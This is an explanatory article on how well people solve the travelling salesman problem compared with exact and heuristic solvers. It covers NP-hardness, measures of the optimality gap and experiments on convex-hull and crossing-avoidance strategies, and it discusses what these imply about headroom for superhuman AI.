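# Human performance on NP-hard problems and how much room it leaves for superhuman AI

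## NP-hard problems, heuristics and ways to measure the room above humans

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip, or tour, that visits every city once. It is one of a large family of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is both fast and always right. Another is packing a knapsack to the greatest value. People are nonetheless quick and rather good at some of these problems. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 20 million human tours through maps of 10 to 24 cities. The average tour was only about 6 to 11% longer than the shortest possible one.

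Findings like these have been used to question whether an AI system could be far better than a person. People already come within about a tenth of the optimum, the argument goes, and the work of finding the exact optimum grows exponentially for brains and machines alike. Both would therefore have to rely on heuristics, which usually give a good answer quickly but do not guarantee the best one, and no heuristic can beat the optimum. Complexity theory is very useful for assessing the claim about how much computation exact search requires, but how much is left to gain depends a good deal on the choice of measure.

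### Problems, instances and the number of tours

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) defines a problem as a general question with some values left unspecified, and an instance as the problem with those values filled in. Its example of a TSP instance has four cities. The distances are 10 between cities 1 and 2, 5 between 1 and 3, 9 between 1 and 4, 6 between 2 and 3, 9 between 2 and 4, and 3 between 3 and 4. Only three different tours exist. Tour 1-2-4-3 has length 27, 1-2-3-4 has length 28, and 1-3-2-4 has length 29, so 1-2-4-3 is the solution.

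Trying every tour works well for four cities, but the number of tours grows quickly. With the starting point fixed, the other n − 1 cities can follow in (n − 1)! orders, which is the product of all whole numbers from n − 1 down to 1. This counts every tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Ten cities have 181,440 tours. Twenty-four cities, the largest maps that Yan and colleagues used, have about 1.29 × 10²², and a machine that checked a billion tours a second would need about 400,000 years to try them all. For 1,000 cities, according to Princeton University's *6.6 Intractability*, brute force would check only a tiny fraction of the tours even if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer and ran for the universe's lifetime.

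The number of tours shows why exhaustive search fails, but it is a poor guide to how hard an instance is, because nobody has to check tours one by one. In 1962 Bellman, and independently Held and Karp, published a method that builds the best tour out of best partial routes and takes on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 24 cities that is about ten billion steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. Yan and colleagues found the optimum for all 150,000 of their maps with Concorde, an exact solver that uses a different method. It first solves an easier version of the problem in which a link between two cities can be partly in the tour. The answer is often not a valid tour, so Concorde adds constraints that rule out that answer without ruling out any real tour, and solves again. If it is still unclear whether a link belongs in the tour, Concorde splits the problem into a case with the link and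 a case without, and drops any case that it can show contains only tours longer than one it has already found. Concorde has solved an instance of 85,900 cities this way.

### What "NP-hard" means

Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, so they restate the TSP. In the decision version, the task is to decide whether any tour is at most a given length, for example whether the four-city map has a tour of 28 or less. In the optimisation version, the task is to find the shortest tour. The optimisation version is at least as hard, because anyone who can find the shortest tour can answer the decision version by comparing that tour's length with the given one.

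*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) defines P as the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most k × nᶜ steps for every instance of size n, where k and c are fixed numbers. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. A jigsaw puzzle, the example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, may take a painstaking search to complete, but anyone can see at a glance whether it is complete. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for all of them. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability, the NP problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, is NP-hard. In 1972 Richard Karp showed the same for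 many other problems, including the decision version of the TSP.

Nobody knows a quick way, in general, to check an answer to the optimisation version. Someone with a tour of length 27 can confirm by addition that it is under 28, but to confirm that it is the shortest, they would have to rule out every alternative. A person who draws the best tour through 24 points therefore normally has no way of knowing that it is the best.

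No one has proved that fast exact methods are impossible, though most researchers believe they are. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that the hardest of these problems take exponential time with any algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describes this hypothesis as widely believed, though open. The premise that the time needed for exact search grows exponentially for everyone therefore rests on a very well supported conjecture.

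Exponential time complexity describes the worst case. Garey and Johnson point out that if an algorithm has time complexity 2ⁿ, at least one instance of size n takes that long, but most instances might take far less. They mention that methods for the knapsack problem worked so well in practice that many people regarded it as solved, despite the exponential worst case. Bossaerts and colleagues report that for several NP-hard problems the most demanding instances cluster in a narrow range of certain parameters. However, many of the real-world instances that researchers have examined were hard. Still, size alone does not make an instance difficult, and exponential growth is hardly a problem for a computer at the sizes on which psychologists usually test people.

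### What a thousand times more computation adds

Suppose that exact search takes 2ⁿ steps and that each step lasts a microsecond. Garey and Johnson's table then gives one second for n = 20, 12.7 days for n = 40 and 366 centuries for n = 60. Now suppose that a new computer is 1,000 times faster. If the old machine could carry out T steps in an hour, the largest instance within its reach had n = log₂T. The new one reaches

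log₂(1,000 × T) = log₂T + log₂1,000 ≈ n + 9.97.

If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps to solve an instance of size n, a thousandfold gain in speed adds about 10 to the size it can solve in the same time. Someone who could solve instances of size 50 could then solve size 60, and a millionfold gain would bring them to size 70. If the algorithm took n⁵ steps, the thousandfold gain would nearly quadruple the size.

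This exponential wall mainly limits what extra hardware can do. If somebody found an algorithm that took 2 to the power n/2 steps instead of 2ⁿ, the same computer could solve problems of size 100 instead of 50 in the same time, although the growth would still be exponential. Garey and Johnson describe most exponential algorithms as variations on exhaustive search, and say that polynomial ones generally come from a deeper insight into the structure of a problem. The calculation above covers only speed, not insight, so it does not show that more intelligence cannot help with exact solving.

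### Why the wall does not settle solution quality

Unlike an exact algorithm, a heuristic is not guaranteed to return the best solution. The simplest heuristic for the TSP is the nearest-neighbour rule, which moves from each city to the closest one not yet visited. It is fast, but because it considers only the next step, it often leaves a few cities that require a long detour at the end.

NP-hardness concerns the guarantee of an optimum on every instance. Fast methods may still come close to the optimum, and some may come closer than others. In the 1970s, Christofides and Serdyukov found a polynomial-time method for the TSP whose tours are never more than one and a half times the optimal length, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. Programs do much better in practice, and for many maps with millions of cities they have produced tours provably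 within 2 to 3% of the optimum.

For some other NP-hard problems, theorists have proved that even getting within a certain factor of the optimum is NP-hard, so exponential running time can limit solution quality too. Whether it does has to be shown for each problem separately. For tours on a map, the optimum itself limits the improvement over a human solution. A tour that is 10% longer than the optimum can be shortened by at most about 9%.

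### Four measures of headroom

Headroom is the measurable distance between human performance and the best performance that anyone has achieved or could achieve. The usual way to express it for tours is the optimality gap,

gap = (length of the tour − length of the shortest tour) / length of the shortest tour,

written as a percentage. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) describes it as the standard measure of how well a TSP solver performs. The exact success rate, the second measure, is stricter. It is the share of attempts that reach the best possible solution, and a near miss counts for nothing.

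In an invented example, the shortest tour of a map is 100 km, a person draws a tour of 110 km, and visiting the cities in random order takes 250 km. The person's optimality gap is only 10%, but their exact success is zero because they missed the shortest tour. The normalised score is the optimality gap rescaled so that a stated baseline scores 0% and the optimum scores 100%. With the random tour as the baseline, the person scores (250 − 110)/(250 − 100), or about 93%. The table adds a nearest-neighbour tour of 125 km and a machine's tour of 101 km, also invented, and shows how the scores change when the nearest-neighbour tour is the baseline.

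| Tour | Length | Optimality gap | Score, random baseline | Score, nearest-neighbour baseline | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 250 km | 150% | 0% | negative | no |
| Nearest neighbour | 125 km | 25% | 83% | 0% | no |
| Person | 110 km | 10% | 93% | 60% | no |
| Machine | 101 km | 1% | 99% | 96% | no |
| Optimum | 100 km | 0% | 100% | 100% | yes |

Almost any sensible method looks excellent against a random baseline, even a crude rule like nearest neighbour, so anyone who quotes a normalised score should state its baseline. Yan and colleagues do this when they score people's choices of the next city. They take the share of choices that belong to an optimal route, subtract the share that blind guessing would get right, and divide by one minus the guessing share. With four cities left, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so 85% correct choices would score (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75,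 or 80%.

The machine's tour in the table is 8% shorter than the person's, and its excess over the optimum is a tenth of the person's. A haulage firm would care about the 8% because it pays for kilometres, while someone who needs the true optimum would reject both tours. In real data, too, tours can be fairly close to the optimum on average even when almost none reach it. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the share of optimal tours falls to roughly zero at 24 cities, where the average gap is still only 11%.

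The third measure is time taken, which means little unless solution quality is reported with it. Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, found that human solution times rose roughly linearly from 10 to 120 points. This does not show that people have overcome NP-hardness, because their solutions were not guaranteed to be optimal. The fourth measure is the largest problem that can be solved to a given quality within a given time. By this measure, the room above humans can be enormous even where the percentage gap on small maps is small. A person might draw a decent tour through 120 points, but 85,900 points would be far harder, and the percentage gap on small maps does not capture that difference.

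### Which human, and which machine

Experiments also differ in what they allow the person to use. The simplest compare an unaided person with a machine. Yan and colleagues' participants played on their own devices, with two seconds per city and no feedback on the length of their tours. They were told to make tours short, but the prizes depended on how many blocks of puzzles they completed. Their average gap fairly represents quick human work, but a careful person with ten minutes, a pencil and an eraser could probably do better.

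Comparing a person who has a computer with a machine that works alone is different from comparing unaided people with machines, but it is easy to slip from one to the other without noticing. In a knapsack experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, participants tried out sets of items on a screen that added up the values and weights for them, so they did the searching but not the arithmetic. If a person may also run Concorde, AI has almost no room to do better on tours, since Concorde finds the exact optimum for any 24-city map. An AI system could then be better only at something else, such as inventing a better solver or recognizing that a messy practical task is a TSP. This comparison is the relevant one for judging what AI adds to a world that already has good software, but it has little bearing on what human brains can do.

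Finally, one can compare heuristics with each other, without human participants, at equal computation. The computation must be equal because most heuristics improve when they run longer. *Learning 2-opt Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a neural network to improve a tour by repeatedly removing two links and reconnecting the pieces. After 500 such steps, its average gap was 0.01% on 20 cities, 0.36% on 50 and 1.84% on 100. After 1,000 steps, the gap on 100 cities fell to 1.26%. A rival method with a 1.5% gap on 100 cities would therefore beat this one at 500 steps and lose to it at 1,000. Two programs can be compared fairly by fixing the number of steps or the processor time. But a second of human vision and a second on a processor are different quantities, with no agreed conversion between them, so the claim that humans and machines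 "both use heuristics" leaves open how good each one's heuristics are for the effort spent.

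## How short human tours are, and how time and error grow with more cities

In 1996 MacGregor and Ormerod published two experiments that later studies of human tours still cite. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) describes their methods. In the first experiment, 45 people drew tours through seven maps of 10 points. In the second, 20 people did the same with seven maps of 20 points. Participants worked in group sessions, chose their own starting points and had up to five minutes for each map.

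The average human tour was 3.8% longer than the shortest one on the 10-point maps and 6.3% longer on the 20-point maps. People clearly beat the simplest heuristic, the nearest-neighbour rule. Averaged over all possible starting points, its tours were 6.0% longer than the shortest on six of the 10-point maps and 11.5% longer on the 20-point maps. A slightly better heuristic, cheapest insertion, beat the average person, with tours 0.9% and 4.1% longer than the shortest. It starts from the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points, and adds the other points one at a time wherever the detour is smallest. MacGregor and colleagues stress that the best human tours were shorter than those of any heuristic they tried, but this compares the best of 20 or 45 people with a single run of a rule.

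The experiments showed no sign of experts, since people who did well on one map were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next. But with so few maps and such small gaps, luck could easily have hidden modest differences in skill.

### Random tours as a yardstick

The average human tour in these experiments was also shorter than 99.9% of random tours. This is a weak standard because there are so many possible tours. On a 10-city map, a tour that beats 99.9% of the others may still be longer than about 180 of them. A 20-city map has about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, so the best 0.1% includes about 60 trillion.

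Random tours also get worse relative to the shortest tour as the number of cities grows. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are on average 0.52 apart, so a random tour through n cities has an average length of about 0.52 × n. The shortest tour grows much more slowly. According to *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019), its average length is 2.87 for 10 random cities, 3.83 for 20 and 7.76 for 100. A random tour is therefore about 80% longer than the shortest at 10 cities, 170% longer at 20 and 570% longer at 100. This means a method can beat random tours by more as cities are added without getting any closer to the shortest tour.

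Pizlo, Stefanov and colleagues, in *Traveling Salesman Problem*, simulated random 10-city tours and found a similar average, about 85% longer than the shortest tour. When they kept only the tours that never cross themselves, the average fell to 35%. Avoiding crossings and otherwise choosing at random therefore removes more than half of the excess length.

### Twenty million quick tours

The largest collection of human tours is the tsp150k dataset of Yan and colleagues. Between May and September 2023, 1,232 people played the TSP as a game inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. They tapped the cities one after another, starting from a marked city. Each block had 40 maps, eight of each of five sizes in random order, and took about five minutes. The researchers excluded the whole block if a player ran out of time on any map. This left 20,786,680 tours by 1,107 people through 150,000 maps, or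 about 139 tours for each map. The average player contributed almost 19,000 tours, which at five minutes a block is nearly 40 hours of play, so the players were very practised, although they never learned how long their tours were.

| Cities | Different tours | Mean gap | Mean time | Time per city | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 6.2% | 3.5 s | 0.35 s | 20 s |
| 12 | 20 million | 7.2% | 4.3 s | 0.36 s | 24 s |
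| 15 | 44 billion | 8.4% | 5.3 s | 0.35 s | 30 s |
| 19 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9.8% | 6.7 s | 0.35 s | 38 s |
| 24 | 1.29 × 10²² | 11.0% | 8.7 s | 0.36 s | 48 s |

The mean time divided by the number of cities hardly changes as maps grow. This time per city includes moving the finger, and players paused longest before their first choice, so they cannot have spent much time weighing each later one. Players put the same effort into each city on large maps as on small ones, and their gap nearly doubled. A better measure of how quickly the problem gets harder for people would be how much more time they need at 24 cities to keep the gap at 6%, but the data do not include this.

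The gap also grows more slowly as maps get larger. It rises by half a percentage point for each added city between 10 and 12 cities, but by only a quarter of a point between 19 and 24.

Exact success could drop to roughly zero at 24 cities even if people chose each next city as well as they do on smaller maps. Yan and colleagues found that, after a slight dip at the second city, the quality of people's next-city choices stayed about level for the rest of the tour. A single wrong choice is enough to miss the optimal tour, though it may add very little to the length. If a hypothetical player made a choice consistent with an optimal tour 90% of the time, they would get ten choices right about 35% of the time, but 24 choices right only about 8% of the time.

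The time limit probably didn't cause the errors, since players on average used less than a fifth of the time they had. The rewards are a more likely cause. Players earned one credit for each completed block, and each week about 300 of those with the most credits received 25 yuan. Two of the top 200 also won 500 yuan in a lottery. Someone who spent twice as long on every map would have completed about half as many blocks and earned nothing extra for shorter tours.

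### What people do when they take more care

Pizlo and colleagues tested only five people, three of whom co-wrote the study, but gave them much better conditions for careful work. Each person solved 25 random maps each of 6, 10, 20 and 50 cities. They could undo moves or start over, and although they knew the computer recorded their times, nobody pressed them to be quick. On 10-city maps, their tours were on average less than 1% longer than the shortest possible, and they found the optimum 60 to 85% of the time. At 50 cities, three of the five each found one optimal tour in 25 attempts. The slowest person made the smallest errors, even though he had solved only a few such maps before.

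On maps of 10 cities, the average human gap is 6.2% in the WeChat game, 3.8% in MacGregor and Ormerod's group sessions and under 1% among Pizlo's five subjects. The maps differed, and people who study the TSP for a living are not typical. Still, the gap varies more between these studies at 10 cities than it does between 10 and 24 cities within the WeChat game. How carefully people work seems to matter at least as much as the number of cities over this range, and any figure for human performance on tours depends heavily on the conditions.

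*The traveling salesman problem* (Graham, Joshi and Pizlo, 2000) tested people on maps of 6 to 30 cities. Their tours were optimal or nearly optimal, and the average time grew linearly with the number of cities. There were only six participants, including the three authors. The authors worked to a deadline while the others had no time limit, and the amount of practice also varied.

These weaknesses led Dry, Lee, Vickers and Hughes to run a larger experiment, which they report in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. Forty people each drew one tour at each of 12 sizes, from 10 to 120 points. The researchers picked maps that were typical for their size from thousands of random ones, so that an unusually easy or hard layout would not distort the comparison. Participants drew links with a mouse in any order, could delete them, and had no time limit. After each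 map, they saw how much longer their tour was than the estimated optimum.

The average gap rose with size and then levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 points. The average time in seconds was close to

time = 6.3 + 1.71 × n,

which gives 23 seconds for 10 points and about three and a half minutes for 120. For 24 points the formula gives 47 seconds, more than five times as long as the WeChat players took. The WeChat players had already reached an 11% gap at that size.

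The levelling off suggests that people cope well with size, but one reason for caution is that Dry and colleagues only estimated the optimum. They used simulated annealing, a heuristic that keeps making small changes to a tour and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. If the heuristic fell further short of the optimum on larger maps, the true gap between human and optimal tours kept growing while the measured gap stayed flat.

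The other reason is a small set of tours that MacGregor and colleagues report for a single 100-point map. Eight students drew tours averaging 31,700 in length, while the shortest tour the researchers had, from their computer model, was 23,784. The average gap was therefore at least 33%, or at least 20% without one student's extraordinarily long tour. This sample is too small to overturn an experiment with 40 people and 240 maps, but it suggests that 11% is not an upper limit.

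Performance gets much worse when people rush on large maps. Dumnić, Dupljanin and colleagues (2019), in *PathGame*, collected 16,053 tours through 10 to 196 points from 164 players of an online game. The points lay on a grid, and the game measured distances along the grid lines. Players had instructions to connect the points as quickly as they could, although shorter routes also raised their scores. Times rose with the number of points up to about 30 points, then stayed near 21 seconds. The average human tour was 12% longer than the nearest-neighbour tour, whereas MacGregor and Ormerod's participants had easily beaten that rule. Beyond about 150 points, many players stopped planning a route and swept across the grid in a fixed pattern.

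### Why linear time is not an efficient solution

Linear time is not evidence that people have got around NP-hardness, because these tours were not guaranteed to be the shortest. Connecting the points at random would also take linear time, since each point needs one click. The PathGame players took roughly constant time over a wide range of sizes, but they did so by letting their tours get longer, not by solving the TSP in constant time.

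The time measurements have other limits. Complexity theory deals with the worst case, but as Pizlo and colleagues point out, an experimenter can only measure average times. An average cannot be longer than the worst case, so it only sets a lower bound on it. The measured times also include hand movements. When more points share the same screen, they lie closer together, so each mouse movement takes less time. Planning time could therefore grow faster than linearly while total time still looked linear.

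Dry and colleagues tried to separate decision time from movement time. They asked five other people to trace tours already on the screen, which requires movement but no planning, and subtracted those times from the original ones. The remaining decision time grew by about 1.07 seconds per point. A straight line fitted it well. A curve proportional to n × ln n, where n is the number of points, bends slightly upwards and fitted slightly better, but the researchers considered the difference too small to choose between them. They ruled out growth with the square of n, which was more than 2,000 times less likely given the data. A second experiment with 70 new participants gave the same pattern.

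People cannot be searching more than a tiny part of the possible tours, because the number of tours grows too quickly with the number of cities. Dry and colleagues add that vision may pick out clusters and outlines across the whole map at once, before any step-by-step planning begins. If so, the time people take is a poor measure of how many operations their brains perform, and it is not really comparable to the number of steps in a computer program.

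A better test of exact solving would fix the quality of the tour and measure how long people take to reach it. Sengupta and Fränti (2021), in *Comparison of eleven measures for estimating difficulty of open-loop TSP instances*, came close to this with a computer game called Dots. Players connected 4 to 50 random dots in a path that did not have to return to the start, and the game ended only when they had found the shortest such path. Time increased with the number of dots, but the correlation was a fairly modest 0.38 over 12,244 completed games.

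This result is hard to use as a measure of unaided solving because the screen showed how far each completed path was from the optimum, so players knew when to stop. The researchers also excluded games longer than five minutes because players sometimes walked away and came back, but this may have removed the difficult cases in which exponential growth would show.

### Layouts that make a map hard

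The number of cities explains only part of the difficulty. If all the cities lie on the convex hull, the shortest tour follows that outline, and 1,000 cities are as easy as 10, apart from the extra drawing. In MacGregor and Ormerod's experiments, difficulty depended on the number of points inside the outline rather than the total number.

Sengupta and Fränti review many such features. People do better when the points form clusters, particularly near the edge of the map, and worse when the points are evenly spaced. They also do better when the shortest tour rarely dips inwards from the outline. Three studies in the review found that having more points on the hull makes a map easier, and two found the opposite, though one of the two measured which puzzles people preferred to solve rather than how well they solved them.

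Sengupta and Fränti also propose their own measure, the number of branches in the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If the tree has no branches, it is already the shortest open path. At each branch, the player has to decide which arm to visit first. They tested the measure on 252 plays of an outdoor game in which people with smartphones visited 4 to 27 real places. The number of wrong choices had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of branches and 0.45 with the number of places. With so few plays, the margin of error was about 0.24 either way, so the number of branches may predict wrong choices no better than the number of places does. On the much larger Dots dataset, the number of points predicted solving time slightly better than the number of branches did.

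None of the eleven measures predicted the optimality gap in the outdoor game, where the highest correlation was 0.16. Sengupta and Fränti suspect that navigation and the surroundings mattered more than the puzzle. Another possibility is that people make more wrong choices when a layout has many plausible routes, but each one adds little to the tour's length because the alternatives are almost equally long.

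The features that make maps harder for people mostly slow down exact solvers too. The number of branches correlated with Concorde's running time at 0.69 on the outdoor maps and 0.56 on Dots. Clusters, however, help people but may make maps harder for some programs. An earlier study in Sengupta and Fränti's review found that they did so for ant colony optimisation, a heuristic that builds many tours partly at random and favours links that appeared in good earlier ones.

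### Computers on the same task

*An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* reports that Concorde took an average of about 1 millisecond to find the shortest tour of a random map with up to 30 cities, 10 milliseconds with 50 and a quarter of a second with 100. At 1 millisecond each, all 150,000 maps in the WeChat game would take about two and a half minutes. The average player needed 8.7 seconds for a single 24-city map, thousands of times as long, and drew a tour 11% longer than the shortest one.

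Concorde's time grows faster than people's. Between 50 and 100 cities, it increases 25-fold, while people's time in Dry and colleagues' experiment roughly doubles. Even at 100 cities, though, people took about three minutes, around 700 times as long as Concorde. Unlike people, Concorde also keeps the error at zero as the number of cities grows.

The computation needed for exact solving does eventually become a problem. The same paper estimates that producing whole datasets of solved maps with more than 1,000 cities would be impractical on its server. Concorde has solved a single map of 85,900 cities, but people use heuristics for routine work at that scale.

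Heuristic solvers now find tours very close to optimal. *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) compared five of them on five maps of 10,150 to 13,584 cities whose optimal tours were known. Given an hour, every solver produced tours that averaged at most 0.02% longer than optimal on every map. The paper's own solver, which uses a neural network to guide its search, averaged at most 0.0025% longer, but an older genetic algorithm did about as well. Most of the machine advantage on tours therefore seems to come from conventional software that specialists have refined over decades, rather than from recent progress in machine learning.

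MacGregor and colleagues mention a 1971 study in which people working with a computer produced tours at least as short as those of the computer alone, and often shorter. People could still improve on the heuristics of that time, but a tour within 0.02% of the optimum can hardly be shortened.

There appear to be no human results on maps with anywhere near 13,509 cities. The largest maps in these experiments had 120 points with ordinary straight-line distances, or 196 on PathGame's grid. At the pace of Dry and colleagues' participants, a 13,509-city tour would take more than six hours, and nobody knows whether the gap would stay near 11% once the map no longer fitted comfortably on a screen. Even on small maps, nobody seems to have given a large group of ordinary people unlimited time on 24 cities, paid them for short tours and compared the results with exact optima. Such an experiment would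 be cheap and would show how much of the 11% is due to haste.

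## Boundary following and crossing avoidance in human tours

People can consider only a tiny share of the possible tours, so something must guide them towards short ones. Some psychologists think people follow the convex hull, the outline of the map, and fit in the other points along the way. Others think people mainly avoid crossing their own path. Two facts of plane geometry make these accounts hard to tell apart.

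### Why the shortest tour has no crossings

Suppose a tour goes from A to C and later from B to D, and these two links cross at a point X. Removing both links leaves two paths, one from C to B and the other from D back to A. Linking A to B and C to D joins these paths into a single tour, which goes from A to B, follows the first path backwards to C, continues to D and follows the second path back to A.

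The new tour is shorter because of the triangle inequality, the rule that a straight line between two points is shorter than a detour through a third. AB is shorter than the route from A to B through X, and CD is shorter than the route from C to D through X, so

AB + CD < (AX + XB) + (CX + XD) = AC + BD.

Any tour with a crossing can therefore be shortened, so the shortest tour has no crossings. If the four points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the swap replaces two diagonals (total length 2.83) with two sides (total length 2). The proof assumes straight-line distances and four points that do not all lie on one line.

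### Why it follows the hull

A tour without crossings also visits the hull points in their order around the hull, possibly with interior points in between. If a tour broke this order, it would at some stage go from a hull point P to a hull point Q that is not next to P on the hull, visiting only interior points, if any, on the way. This stretch would divide the area inside the hull in two, with at least one hull point on each side. The rest of the tour, from Q back to P, would have to visit the hull points on both sides. Since straight links between the points never leave the hull, it could only get from one side to the other by crossing the stretch from P to Q.

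The shortest tour has no crossings, so it visits the points on the convex hull in order, as Flood noted in 1956. But a tour can visit those points in order and still cross itself among the interior points.

Requiring a tour to visit the cities on the convex hull in order rules out most tours. If h cities lie on the hull, only 2/(h − 1)! of all tours meet this requirement, however many interior cities there are. On a 10-city map with six cities on the hull, that is one tour in 60, which leaves 3,024 tours.

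But a tour without crossings can still be very long. Suppose there are two columns of ten points, 10 cm apart, with 1 cm between neighbours in each column, and one more point 1 cm to the left of the left column, halfway up. A tour that goes up one column and down the other is about 39 cm long. A tour that zigzags between the columns row by row and returns through the extra point also has no crossings but is about 118 cm long.

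*Approximation Ineffectiveness of a Tour-Untangling Heuristic* (2023) examines a method that only removes crossings from a tour. On random maps, the method performed far better than the paper's theoretical analysis suggested.

### The convex hull model

Cheapest insertion, the heuristic that starts from the hull, can add its next point anywhere on the map. MacGregor and colleagues considered this unlike human behaviour, since people usually draw from one point to the next. Their model keeps the outline but works sequentially:

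1. Sketch the convex hull as a guide, without drawing it yet.
2. Choose a starting point and a direction at random. From an interior point, go straight to the hull.
3. Look at the link ahead and find the unvisited interior point that fits into it most cheaply.
4. If that point would fit more cheaply into another link, leave it for later and move on to the next point of the tour. Otherwise insert it, and treat the link to the new point as the link ahead.
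5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tour includes every point.

The cost of inserting a point k between i and j is the extra distance it adds,

cost = d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j),

where d is the distance between two points. MacGregor and colleagues also tried another rule, which inserts the point where the angle between its two new links is largest, but cheapest insertion matched human tours better.

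In one example, the four hull points are A (0, 0), B (12, 0), C (12, 9) and D (0, 9), and the two interior points are E (5, 4) and F (8, 6). The outline has length 42. Inserting E between A and B adds 6.40 + 8.06 − 12, or 2.47, to the length. The table lists the added length for every possible first insertion.

| Point | Between A and B | Between B and C | Between C and D | Between D and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
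| E | 2.47 | 7.66 | 3.67 | 4.47 |
| F | 5.21 | 3.21 | 1.54 | 9.54 |

Suppose the model starts at C and heads for D. F fits best between C and D, so the model inserts it there. The loop now contains a link from F to D, and inserting E into that link would add only 2.13 to the length, less than the 2.47 it would add between A and B. The model therefore inserts E after F and produces the tour C-F-E-D-A-B, which has a length of about 45.7 and is the shortest of all 60 possible tours.

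If the model starts at A and heads for B, it processes E before it has placed F. At that point, E adds the least length between A and B, so the model inserts it there and later inserts F between C and D. The resulting tour is about 46.0 long, 0.7% longer than the best one. Different starting points can thus lead to different tours, which is one reason the model produces a range of solutions, as a group of people does.

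MacGregor and colleagues ran the model once for each person who had solved a map. Its average tour length differed from the human average by 1.6% on the 10-point maps and 2.6% on the 20-point maps. On a 48-point map that 103 people had solved, the average length was 602 for the model and 606 for people. The worst human tours were longer than any the model produced, perhaps because people, unlike the model, misjudge distances. On the same map, 72% of the people who marked their starting point had begun on the hull, which contained only 29% of the points.

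However, similar tour lengths are weak evidence of a similar method, because any two methods that find good tours will produce similar lengths. *Some Tours are More Equal than Others* (Tak, Plaisier and van Rooij, 2008) compared the shapes of the tours instead. On five of its six sets of points, the model's tours differed substantially and systematically from human ones.

### The case for crossing avoidance

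In 2003 Iris van Rooij, Ulrike Stege and Alissa Schactman argued that there was no evidence for the convex hull model. They proposed that people try to avoid crossings because they can see that crossings waste distance. They did not claim that avoiding crossings is all people do, or that nobody follows the hull.

Van Rooij and her co-authors mainly argue that only tours with crossings can show whether people follow the hull for its own sake. The geometry above forces a tour without crossings to follow the hull whatever the person is trying to do, and 444 of the 455 tours in MacGregor and Ormerod's experiments had no crossings. Van Rooij's team collected 1,826 tours from several experiments and found 117 with crossings. Only 45 of these, or 38%, kept hull order, and the team saw no sign of a tendency to follow the hull.

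I would be hard to say what percentage would have been such a sign.

The 38% figure is far above chance, since random tours with six hull points keep hull order only one time in 60. But a person who makes one crossing usually draws a sensible tour elsewhere, and such a tour may keep hull order even if the person was not trying to follow the hull. The figure therefore supports neither side very strongly.

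In 16 of the 117 tours, the participant bent a line around a point to avoid a crossing that straight lines would have made. Some participants may have thought that the rules forbade crossings, in which case part of their apparent skill came from misunderstanding the task.

The critics also found that on some maps the convex hull model returns to its starting point before it has included every interior point. It then has to go around again and break links it has already made, which is unlike how people draw tours.

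### Experiments that tried to separate the two accounts

The model's developers replied in 2004, first generating 100 random tours without crossings for each of six 10-point maps. The average gap ranged from 15 to 21% across the maps, compared with 0.8 to 3.8% for people. Avoiding crossings is clearly not enough to explain how good human tours are, but proponents of the crossing-avoidance hypothesis had not claimed that it was.

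Their first experiment varied the number of interior points and the total number of points separately. Each student solved maps of either 20 or 40 points, some with 5 interior points and some with 15. The table shows the average gaps.

| Total points | 5 interior points | 15 interior points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Tours got significantly worse with more interior points, but not with more points in total. The convex hull model predicts this because it treats the order of the hull points as given. However, the analysis included only 21 people, whose results varied widely, so it could easily have missed an effect of the total number of points. The result is also consistent with crossing avoidance, since a tour without crossings must visit the hull points in their order around the hull.

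Only 13 tours had crossings. In 11 of them, the crossing came on the last line, although an earlier choice had made it inevitable. On the 20-point maps, people made that choice around the eighth line on average. They seem to avoid crossings one line at a time, without looking far enough ahead to prevent later ones.

In the second experiment, 117 students each solved a map with nine hull points and one interior point. Such a map has exactly nine tours without crossings, one for each gap between neighbouring hull points where the interior point can go. If people only avoided crossings, they would choose all nine about equally often. With the interior point slightly off centre, 22 of 52 people chose the gap that added the least length to the tour and 14 chose the next best, while four of the gaps were never chosen. Added length explained over 90% of the variation in how often people chose each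 gap. This shows that people care about length as well as crossings, but they were told to find the shortest tour, so the result is little evidence about whether they start from the hull.

The third experiment used the same students and was designed to provoke crossings. Some of the points lay along a smooth curve, which encouraged people to continue in a direction that would later force a crossing. Crossings appeared in 24 of 50 tours when the outline was hard to see and in 13 of 51 when it was clearer. The reply reports a probability of less than one in 1,000 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives about one in 50. The result still suggests that a visible outline helps people avoid crossings. It also shows that they don't reliably do so when the layout encourages a path that leads to one.

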